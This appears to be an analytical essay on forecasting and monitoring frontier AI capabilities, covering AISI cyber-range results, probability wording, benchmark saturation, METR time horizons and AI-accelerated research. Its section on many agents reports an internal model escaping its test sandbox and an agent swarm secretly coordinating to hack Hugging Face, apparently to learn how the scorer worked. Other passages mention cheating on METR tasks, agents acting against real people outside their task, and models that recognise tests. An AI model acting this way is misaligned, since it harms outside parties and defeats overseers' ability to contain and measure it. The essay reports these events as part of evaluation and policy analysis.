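According to RAND's review, estimates for two versions of AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved from about 50 years away to about five. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his forecast later, from about 2027 to about 2030. New evidence should change a forecast, but if a forecaster's revisions keep going in the same direction, and an outsider could have predicted that, the earlier forecasts left out something already known.

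Forecasts can also change what they predict. RAND's example is Moore's law, an observation about the growth of computer chips that became a target for the whole industry. Similarly, a prediction of rapid AI progress may attract money and researchers, and a prediction of danger may lead to regulation that slows progress. Some forecasters know a lot about the outcome because they have some control over it. METR's staff were forecasting a figure that depended partly on which tasks they managed to build, and the institute's panelists will settle the AGI question by voting.

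Q16, a public benefit corporation, has announced a quarterly panel that will answer concrete questions about what changed during the quarter. From the answers, Q16 will derive a number between 0 and 1 that represents the panel's belief about how near AI is to a defined threshold. The panel will not measure capability directly, because Q16's founder holds that capability has no natural unit, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 on a capability scale would have no clear meaning. Q16 will publish the median and spread but no individual answers. It planned a practice round for September 2026 and the first full round for October, but no results appear to be public as of November.

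The premise is sound, since even the Epoch Capabilities Index needs two arbitrary anchors. But a belief about how near AI is to the threshold can't yet be scored as a probability. A value of 0.4 could mean a 40% chance that AI has already crossed the threshold, a 40% chance that it will do so by some date, or that it is 40% of the way there. The founder concedes that defining the threshold remains an unsolved problem. Adding a date and a resolution rule would at least make Q16's number testable.

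### How to word an estimate

In his 1964 essay, Kent tried to fix what analysts' phrases mean.

| Phrase | Kent's probability |
|---|---|
| almost certain | 87% to 99% |
| probable | 63% to 87% |
| chances about even | 40% to 60% |
| probably not | 20% to 40% |
| almost certainly not | 2% to 12% |

His colleagues never adopted the scheme, and it has no phrase for some probabilities, such as 15%. Later organisations drew up their own lists. The US National Intelligence Council has used "likely" for anything above an even chance, while the UN's climate panel reserves it for more than 66%. An event with a 55% chance is therefore "likely" on the Council's list and "about as likely as not" on the panel's. The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the phrase.

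Forecasters also have to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence behind that estimate. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about a new kind of test might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and should expect to change that number a lot after the first results. The Brier score doesn't distinguish between the two forecasts, so a reader learns the difference only if the forecaster states it.

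An estimate about the successors to Heron might read:

By June 30, 2027, at least one commercially available system will probably (70%) repair at least half of the faults in the test collection that take a day to fix, for at most $10 each. The middle half of the panel's estimates ranged from 55% to 80%. Confidence in the 70% estimate is low because only one team has tested such faults, and all the faults came from open-source Python projects. Results from a second team could move the estimate by 20 percentage points.

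No result could prove a forecast such as "AI could well handle most day-long repairs before long" wrong. British intelligence found this problem in its own work in 1951. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes a review of 36 assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect", and admitted that some of the wording was equivocal enough to leave a wide margin for error. Leaving out the undecided cases raises the success rate from 69% to 89%. Neither figure includes the Berlin blockade or the North Korean invasion of the South, which the analysts had missed completely.

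## Combining the three layers in one assessment

Cybersecurity is a good subject for a full assessment because one tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has published evidence for all three layers. Suppose an official has to decide in December 2026 whether the advice companies received a year earlier about AI-assisted attacks is still adequate. The relevant capability is breaking into a company's network from start to finish without human help. AISI measures it with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over.

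### The baseline in spring 2026

The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

It is easy to misread 16 steps out of 32 as a 50% success rate. Opus 4.6 never completed the whole attack, and an attacker who gets halfway may gain nothing. The figure doesn't correspond to ten hours of human work either, because some steps may take much longer than others. The average is still useful for comparing models that all fail to finish. A baseline entry might read:

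Before Claude Mythos Preview, the best model AISI had tested completed an average of half the steps in a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model started each run with access to the network and had a budget of 100 million tokens. It did not complete the whole attack in any of 10 runs (95% interval: 0% to 28%).

### Three completions, then six

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

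With so few runs, the usual "plus or minus" formula for an interval works badly. For a model that fails all ten runs, it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 completions in 10 runs, the middle of the interval is 35.6% and its half-width is 24.8 percentage points.

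| Model | Completions of The Last Ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The newer checkpoint completed the range twice as often, but this is weak evidence that it is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine completed runs at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in completion rate from 30% to 60%.

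The first checkpoint could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial network. The newer one completed it in 3 of 10 runs. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, a three-to-none split would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, so it is probably more capable, but these results don't show by how much.

Three completions, the number GPT-5.5 achieved, are enough to show that a model can do the task at all. Because GPT-5.5 comes from a different developer, AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

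The intervals cover only luck between runs on one network, so they say nothing about success rates on other networks.

### The results from December

AISI's record then has a gap, because in August it reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside their task, and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during the pause, so a monitor who took the lack of new range results to mean that little had changed would have been badly wrong.

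On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find.

| Model | Completions of Zero Energy | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
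| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest of the twelve runs, and the median run took about three times as long. An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

The rise from three completions to six could plausibly be luck, but the difference between Sol and the Astra models could not. Even if Sol made only three attempts, there would be a 1 in 364 chance of all of them failing while all eleven of GPT-6 Astra's succeeded. Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt, so the range can't show which is more likely to succeed, only how they differ in time and cost.

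AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the models' skill on this range, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. But the results don't set a floor on success against real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the ways the simulation was easier. It had automated defences but no security team to respond to an attack, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

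A setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models began with more access to internal systems than they should have had, though without login credentials. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Until then, the results are much stronger evidence of what the models can do once they have some access than of whether they can get in.

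### From doubling times to an estimate

AISI's forward-looking evidence comes from a separate set of shorter cyber tasks. AISI uses them to estimate models' time horizons, as METR does for software tasks. It sets the reliability at 80% and allows at most 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

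AISI checked how much the newer estimate, 4.7 months, depended on any one model. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check is useful, but the revision from 8 months to 4.7 was much larger than that range would suggest.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes in late September 2025 would have grown to about 40 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the frontier, so the real trend could be higher. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six and always solved the last one when AISI removed the token limit.

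These results don't give forecasters a reliable growth rate. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so AISI can't measure how much longer a task the newest models could complete. In May, it said it was unclear whether those models had started a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a slower outside estimate from Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. That study used a 50% success rate, and the best models it covers are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, so it doesn't contradict a later acceleration.

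AISI's forecast for the Zero Energy range was wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget gives no probability, so readers can't score the prediction, but if AISI had put it at 90%, its Brier score would be 0.81. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that progress was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI had revised its forecasts upwards all year.

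It may be more useful for the official to ask when open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's safeguards, will have similar abilities. AISI thinks this could happen in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. As a rough calculation, adding the same lag to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would give a similar date, between March and July 2027.

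The gap had narrowed when AISI tested the newer open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra sooner. It could also take longer, because a lag measured on easier tests may not apply to Zero Energy, where the Astra models went far beyond their predecessor, and because a company that trains such a model may decide not to publish its weights. The lag would have to grow to about 16 months for no open-weight model to match GPT-6 Astra by the end of 2027. A 70% probability of a match by then seems reasonable, though someone who gave more weight to the size of Astra's jump could defend 55%.

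### The finding on one page

The finding below puts these pieces together. The confidence levels and the 70% are illustrative judgements, and AISI has not endorsed them.

> AI systems can attack company networks without human help well enough that risk assessments from 2025 are out of date. Before April 2026, no model that AISI had tested could complete a simulated 20-hour attack on a small, weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 runs. In results published on December 1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a better-protected simulated network in all 23 runs that finished. Confidence is high that capability has risen sharply, because the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is too large to be luck and models from two developers had already completed the easier network. Confidence is low that the same success rate would hold against real companies,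 because the simulated network had no security team and a setup error gave the models extra access. The models were tested with their cyber safeguards off, so these results do not describe what the public versions will do for a user. By December 31, 2027, an open-weight model will probably (70%) complete the December version of Zero Energy in at least half of ten or more runs, with a budget no larger than GPT-6 Astra's. Confidence in the 70% is low because it depends on a lag measured on easier tests. AISI's published results will settle this estimate, which is void if AISI publishes no such test. This finding is due for revision in March 2027, or sooner if AISI publishes results from the corrected range or models are tested against a live security team.

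The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion and told organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated, according to Engadget. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

The high confidence in the rise, given in the third paragraph, is enough to justify the official asking companies to review their defences. Telling them how many attacks to expect would also need evidence about attackers and real networks.

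### Comparing the finding with OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability on February 5, 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It assigned Astra the Critical level on September 1, about seven months after it first treated a model as High.

A model has to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal.

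AISI's results are mainly relevant to the second condition. Zero Energy is one simulated network, so it can't show what a model would do to many real systems.

| Part of the second condition | Evidence from Zero Energy | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| only a high-level goal | AISI gave the models an objective and no hints | the objective was narrow |
| novel strategies | the models ran their own experiments and built tools, with no planted route to find | how new the methods were to human experts |
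| end-to-end | the models reached the objective in all 23 finished runs | they began with more access than AISI intended |
| hardened targets | stronger controls and automated defences | no security team, and some protections missing |

Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems fair, but a strict reader could still call the second condition unproven because of the last two rows.

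Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside test, found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but had no successful attacks against fully hardened ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's results, because the two testers may have hardened their targets to different degrees. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If evasion here means avoiding detection, the skill that improved least is also the one that Zero Energy tested least, since no security team was watching.

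OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in August, before all this evidence was available, because it could not rule out the Critical level. It issued its rating in September, and AISI's results appeared three months later. Acting before there is proof makes sense for a dangerous capability, since a developer that waits may release the model before the proof arrives, but it makes the September rating partly a precaution. An analyst who counts OpenAI's rating and AISI's support for it as two measurements should check the evidence behind each.

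The seven months also can't be extrapolated to predict when a further level would follow. They are the interval between two decisions by one company, the first decision was a precaution, and the levels have no units.

### Who publishes what, and how often

No single institution publishes the whole assessment on a regular schedule. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, comes closest to a baseline profile. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025, covered developments in between, which suggests that the experts also found a year between updates too long.

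AISI does more current monitoring. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published the results less than three weeks later. Besides its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it publishes assessments of individual models with its American counterpart. One from July is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Calling it "preliminary" in the title is a sensible way to publish quickly without claiming too much.

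Developers mostly report whether their models have reached thresholds. Anthropic's policy is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. METR's investigation at Anthropic showed that even this schedule can be too slow.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring all three layers. Developers who sign it update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. But developers send the reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may never be able to score the estimates.

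In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". Developers who choose to take part are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected "trusted partners".

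Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, since AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days. But if a model is too capable for the existing ranges, 30 days is far too short to build a new one. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. A government that wants to use the 30 days well therefore has to start work on the next test before it knows which model it will be used on.

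Secrecy keeps the tests out of models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors like the one in Zero Energy's setup, which readers know about only because AISI published it. The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time and money, but it seems a good compromise because the centres could look for mistakes without making the tasks public.

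### How often to reassess, and what should trigger it

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that annual assessments will be "too slow to inform decisions" if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s. To notice sudden jumps as well as extend trends, it recommends following several indicators in real time, including time horizons, results on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

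AISI's cyber results support RAND on this point without any assumptions about the late 2020s. An annual report that closed at the end of November 2025 would have given a doubling time of 8 months. Over the following year, AISI revised that figure to 4.7 months, two models exceeded the new trend, and models completed The Last Ones and then Zero Energy. The official would not have learned any of this until the next edition.

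More frequent reports also bring more false alarms. Anyone writing a monthly bulletin in May would have had to interpret six completions instead of three, with too little evidence to show how much had changed. For cyber capability, a yearly baseline with updates after important results is probably better than a full rewrite every month.

RAND also recommends agreeing in advance on concrete triggers for reassessment. Its examples include AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. RAND adds that several imperfect signals together are more useful than one supposedly definitive measure.

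A trigger of this kind starts a review, whereas an automatic tripwire would impose a measure, such as halting a release, as soon as a score crosses a threshold. The small number of runs in AISI's tests is a good reason to prefer a review. Suppose the threshold were at least one completion in ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% would reach it about 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would miss it about 11% of the time. A tripwire on Zero Energy would also have been set off by a result that the setup error had made easier to achieve.

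A review can take too long if nobody has agreed on what happens in the meantime. OpenAI's conduct in August suggests tightening safeguards provisionally while testing continues, and relaxing them only if the evidence turns out to be weak. For Zero Energy, the official could set the trigger at one completion by any open-weight model, warn companies immediately once that happens, and order another twenty runs before deciding on anything more expensive.

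## Where open-ended and fast-changing capabilities strain the division

The division into a baseline profile, current monitoring and forward estimates works best under four conditions, all of which came into doubt in 2026: the profile stays roughly true between revisions, testers can list the tasks it should cover, systems can do much the same things outside a test as inside it, and forecasters can study the causes of progress separately from AI itself.

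### Leaders that last seven weeks

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months, so a quarterly profile that named the best model would usually be out of date before the next edition.

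In November 2026 the releases came even closer together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index published by Artificial Analysis. But in Anthropic's own results, Carbon led on one test, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%, so Fable 5.2 did not lead on every measure even in the week of its release.

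Frequent changes of leader make the field look more changeable than it is. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 16 points a year since April 2024, which is only about two points every seven weeks. In a table from Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro has 154.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks earlier, has 153.4, each with an interval more than 9 points wide. Some of the 17 changes of leader may therefore have been due to chance, although the overlapping intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is ahead, because the two scores share some errors. A profile can avoid most of this problem by describing what the best systems can do and leaving the name of the leader to current monitoring.

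A baseline profile can become outdated within months when abilities change quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and 62.7% on September 3 in the Standard harness. A profile written in March could have correctly stated that AI systems can't work out unfamiliar games without instructions, but anyone who relied on that entry in September would have been badly misled.

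An entry that AI can do something holds up better than an entry that it can't. The first becomes a lower bound as systems improve, while the second can become false with any new release or better harness. This is a problem for safety work, because a decision to release a model often depends on what the model can't do.

### Tests that stop separating systems

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were this saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, so there is little assurance that a new benchmark will distinguish the best systems for long.

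Their index compares the best score on a test, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. When that difference is small compared with SE, S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call a test highly saturated when S is 0.7 or higher.

Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%. The usual standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which gives an S of 0.05, or low saturation. But Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. The 400 questions then count as 20, the standard error becomes 10.3 points, and S rises to 0.86, or high saturation.

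In their own check using the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29, which may be too high. Their finding that larger tests saturate less is also partly a result of the formula, because more questions automatically lower S.

Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

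A high S means that the best models score close together, which can happen because they all pass or because they all fail. By this formula, ARC-AGI-3 would probably have counted as very highly saturated on the day of its release. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when all models fail, and warn that a new kind of model can make such a test useful again. Testers should therefore keep the tests that every system fails, since the next jump in capability will show up on those.

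### Work without a complete list of tasks

Nobody can list every research project that someone might start next year, so testers can't sample projects at random and calculate a confidence interval, as they can with a collection of software faults.

METR's suite shows how thin the evidence gets as tasks grow longer. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 of its tasks, and only 5 of them take people 16 hours or more. If a model passes all five, the 95% interval for its success rate on tasks like these runs from 57% to 100%, which supports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. If it passes four, the interval runs from 38% to 96% and no longer rules out a success rate below half. (METR's curve also draws on the shorter tasks, but they are weak evidence about much longer ones.)

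This is why METR reported only "at least 16 hours" for the early version of Claude Mythos. That lower bound is still enough for any decision that depends on whether AI can complete day-long tasks about half the time. If both measurements are right, growth from one hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours by April 2026 also means at least four doublings in 14 months, so the average doubling time was at most three and a half months. But such figures can't be used to rank two models that both have "at least 16 hours", or to tell whether growth is now speeding up or slowing down.

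METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that scoring can matter more than the shortage of tasks. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest figure presumably counts those runs as failures and the highest counts them as successes. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equivalent to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The most defensible entry for a profile is about 11 hours, with a note that Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

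Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes limits that METR itself has listed. The tasks are scored automatically, few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource, and none involves other agents. But a lower bound on software tasks is still informative about those tasks.

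The gap between models' performance on tasks a program can score and on other tasks may also be widening. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers find it harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, a task included in METR's November update. Tasks like this are closer to open-ended work, but they need expert judges, so testers can run far fewer of them.

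Another approach is to test AI on problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős consists of open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them. The answers can't leak into training data because they don't exist yet, and a correct solution matters even if the AI solves few of the other problems. Rodriguez mentions that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

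A success rate on such a list would be hard to interpret anyway. Some problems remain open because they are extremely hard, and others because few people have tried them. A few may already have a solution in a paper that the compilers missed, in which case the model may have found the answer instead of working it out. There is no human solution time to compare with the model's, and a failure tells us little about the model, since the best mathematicians have failed too. The list also gets harder as problems are solved and removed. If one model solves 10 of 100 problems and its successor solves 10 of the remaining 90, the second has probably done better, because the easier problems were already gone.

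Unsolved problems are therefore very useful for current monitoring but poorly suited to forward estimates, which require some idea of how hard the next problem is. In a baseline profile, they can support an entry such as "has solved at least one problem that specialists had worked on for decades", provided the entry names the problem and someone has checked the proof.

### What many agents do together

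In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation of an internal model with some of its safeguards lowered. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 1* describes how the model broke out of its isolated test environment and used a swarm of agents to hack into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* gives a shorter account of the same events. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, so the first accounts may have been wrong about the motive.

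Testing one agent at a time can miss such behaviour for two reasons. The first is the small number of attempts. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment, a hundred separate test runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing this. With 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets out.

Communication also matters because it lets all the agents use what one discovers. One of the limits Witkin quotes is METR's remark that coordinating or competing with other agents would probably make tasks harder, but at Hugging Face coordination seems to have made the task easier.

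Compilers can add the number of agents to a capability claim and state whether the agents can communicate. Testers can then run the same task with one agent, ten and a hundred. These tests would be a real improvement, but they can't cover every combination. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a system's capabilities depend on its context, its tools and its interactions with other systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Some abilities will probably enter the profile only after an incident reveals them, so incident records are also evidence of capabilities. Models that recognise when they are being tested add to the problem, because they may act differently elsewhere.

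### When AI speeds up AI research

A forward estimate of AI capability depends on how fast research will go, and research now depends partly on AI. The forecaster therefore has to assume something about the capability of future systems in order to estimate it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a capability index would rise by 15 points a year without help from AI, and that AI currently doubles that pace.

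| Assumption about the speed-up | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI never helped at all | 15 | 30 |
| it fades steadily from double to nothing over two years | 26 | 45 |
| it stays at double | 30 | 60 |
| it grows by 0.5 for every 15 points gained | 39 | 103 |

The last row follows from the equation

pace = 15 × (2 + C/30)

where C is the number of points gained so far. Each gain raises the pace, which brings the next gain sooner. After one year this path is only 9 points ahead of a constant speed-up, about the width of the interval around a single model in Epoch's table. After two years it is 43 points ahead. By the time the data can separate the two assumptions, the two-year forecast has already been used.

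The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's investigation at Anthropic, which put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace. Rodriguez explains that METR thinks AI is the main cause because a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted. The Indian Express reports that people remain in control of the work and mostly use AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

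The result also surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In July, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter warning that the companies were close to automating AI research. The signatories know the work from inside, but their letter is a forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

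There are good reasons for doubt besides the redactions and the easily checked tasks. The 1.9 figure comes from a single company, while Naam uses data from both Google and OpenAI to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. METR's November update supports his argument, because designing evaluations is itself AI research, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. If AI can do the experiments but can't choose good ones, human judgement will limit the pace of research as everything else gets faster.

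The Indian Express reported that employees' estimates of their own productivity, which METR largely discounted, doubled within a few months. If the latest figure of 12 times is roughly right, the bottlenecks between individual tasks and a finished model must already be large.

On balance, a speed-up at Anthropic is probably real, and whether it will compound is still open. The best reply is to track the speed-up in current monitoring and use it to revise the probabilities of a slowdown, a steady trend and an acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and wants developers to track it in a standard way. It also sees why they might not, since a company that publishes such figures alone may give something away to competitors or attract regulators. (AI contributes to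 the forecasts as well. The review states that language models did most of its drafting, with researchers directing, checking and revising.)

### Whether the three layers collapse into one

Some of these problems suggest that the division is no longer useful. If testers reran every test every day, the baseline profile would be the latest value of each score, current monitoring would be the change since the day before, and the forward estimate would be an extrapolation of the scores. An organisation could replace its three products with one stream of data and let readers look up the parts they needed.

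RAND's review leans this way when it recommends monitoring that is closer to quantitative finance than to traditional technology forecasting. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress, which would suit this kind of monitoring. A base model is a model before the training that turns it into an assistant, and its perplexity measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Measuring perplexity doesn't require writing tasks or timing how long people take to do them, and there is no fixed set of questions on which the best models could reach a perfect score. But it leaves out the gains added afterwards by reinforcement learning, tools and a harness, which include much of the recent progress in programming.

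Continuous measurement would largely solve the problem of stale profiles but would do much less for the others. Single-agent scores, however frequent, would not have revealed what 1,200 agents could do together. More frequent measurement also cannot show whether AI's help with research will compound.

The layers are still worth keeping because different evidence would prove each of them wrong. A reader who sees today's score and next year's estimate as points on one line may trust them equally. Share prices change every second, yet investors still distinguish between a company's accounts, the morning's news and a forecast of next year's earnings. The CIA updated its Factbook weekly without turning it into a news service. Costa similarly argues in his audit that each layer of measurement addresses a different question and has its own kind of uncertainty. His layers run from computing resources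 to effects in the world, so he supports the principle of separate layers more than this particular division.

The case for asking separate questions seems stronger than the case for publishing the answers separately. A profile is worth compiling only if its entries stay current for longer than it takes to compile. The OECD's ratings were seven months old when they came out, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score went from almost nothing to 62.7% in less time than that. In the fastest-changing areas, the profile may have to be a section at the top of the monitoring record, with the same people maintaining both.

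### Do the proposed repairs work?

**Expiry dates** help if they depend on the kind of entry. An entry that names the leading model should expire within weeks, while an entry about one fixed version of a model hardly needs a date. For an entry saying "AI can't yet do this", compilers can estimate how long the gap will last. In February 2026, allowing for errors in human task times, the longest time horizon was at least 2.6 doublings short of a working month. An entry saying that AI can't yet do month-long tasks should therefore expire after ten months if each doubling takes four months, or after five if each takes two. Compilers who can't choose between those rates should print the earlier date, though even that would not protect readers from a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

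**Safety margins** set the alarm well below the dangerous level so that developers have time to act. The margin must cover the interval between tests, the response time, and measurement error. Suppose a time horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous, developers test every six months, and a response takes two months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it can quadruple in those eight months. Allowing a further factor of 2.3 for errors in human task times, the alarm belongs at about 17 hours. If the horizon doubles every two months, the alarm belongs at about 4 hours. Models had passed that level by the end of 2025, so an alarm set for such fast progress would already have gone off and could no longer help distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one.

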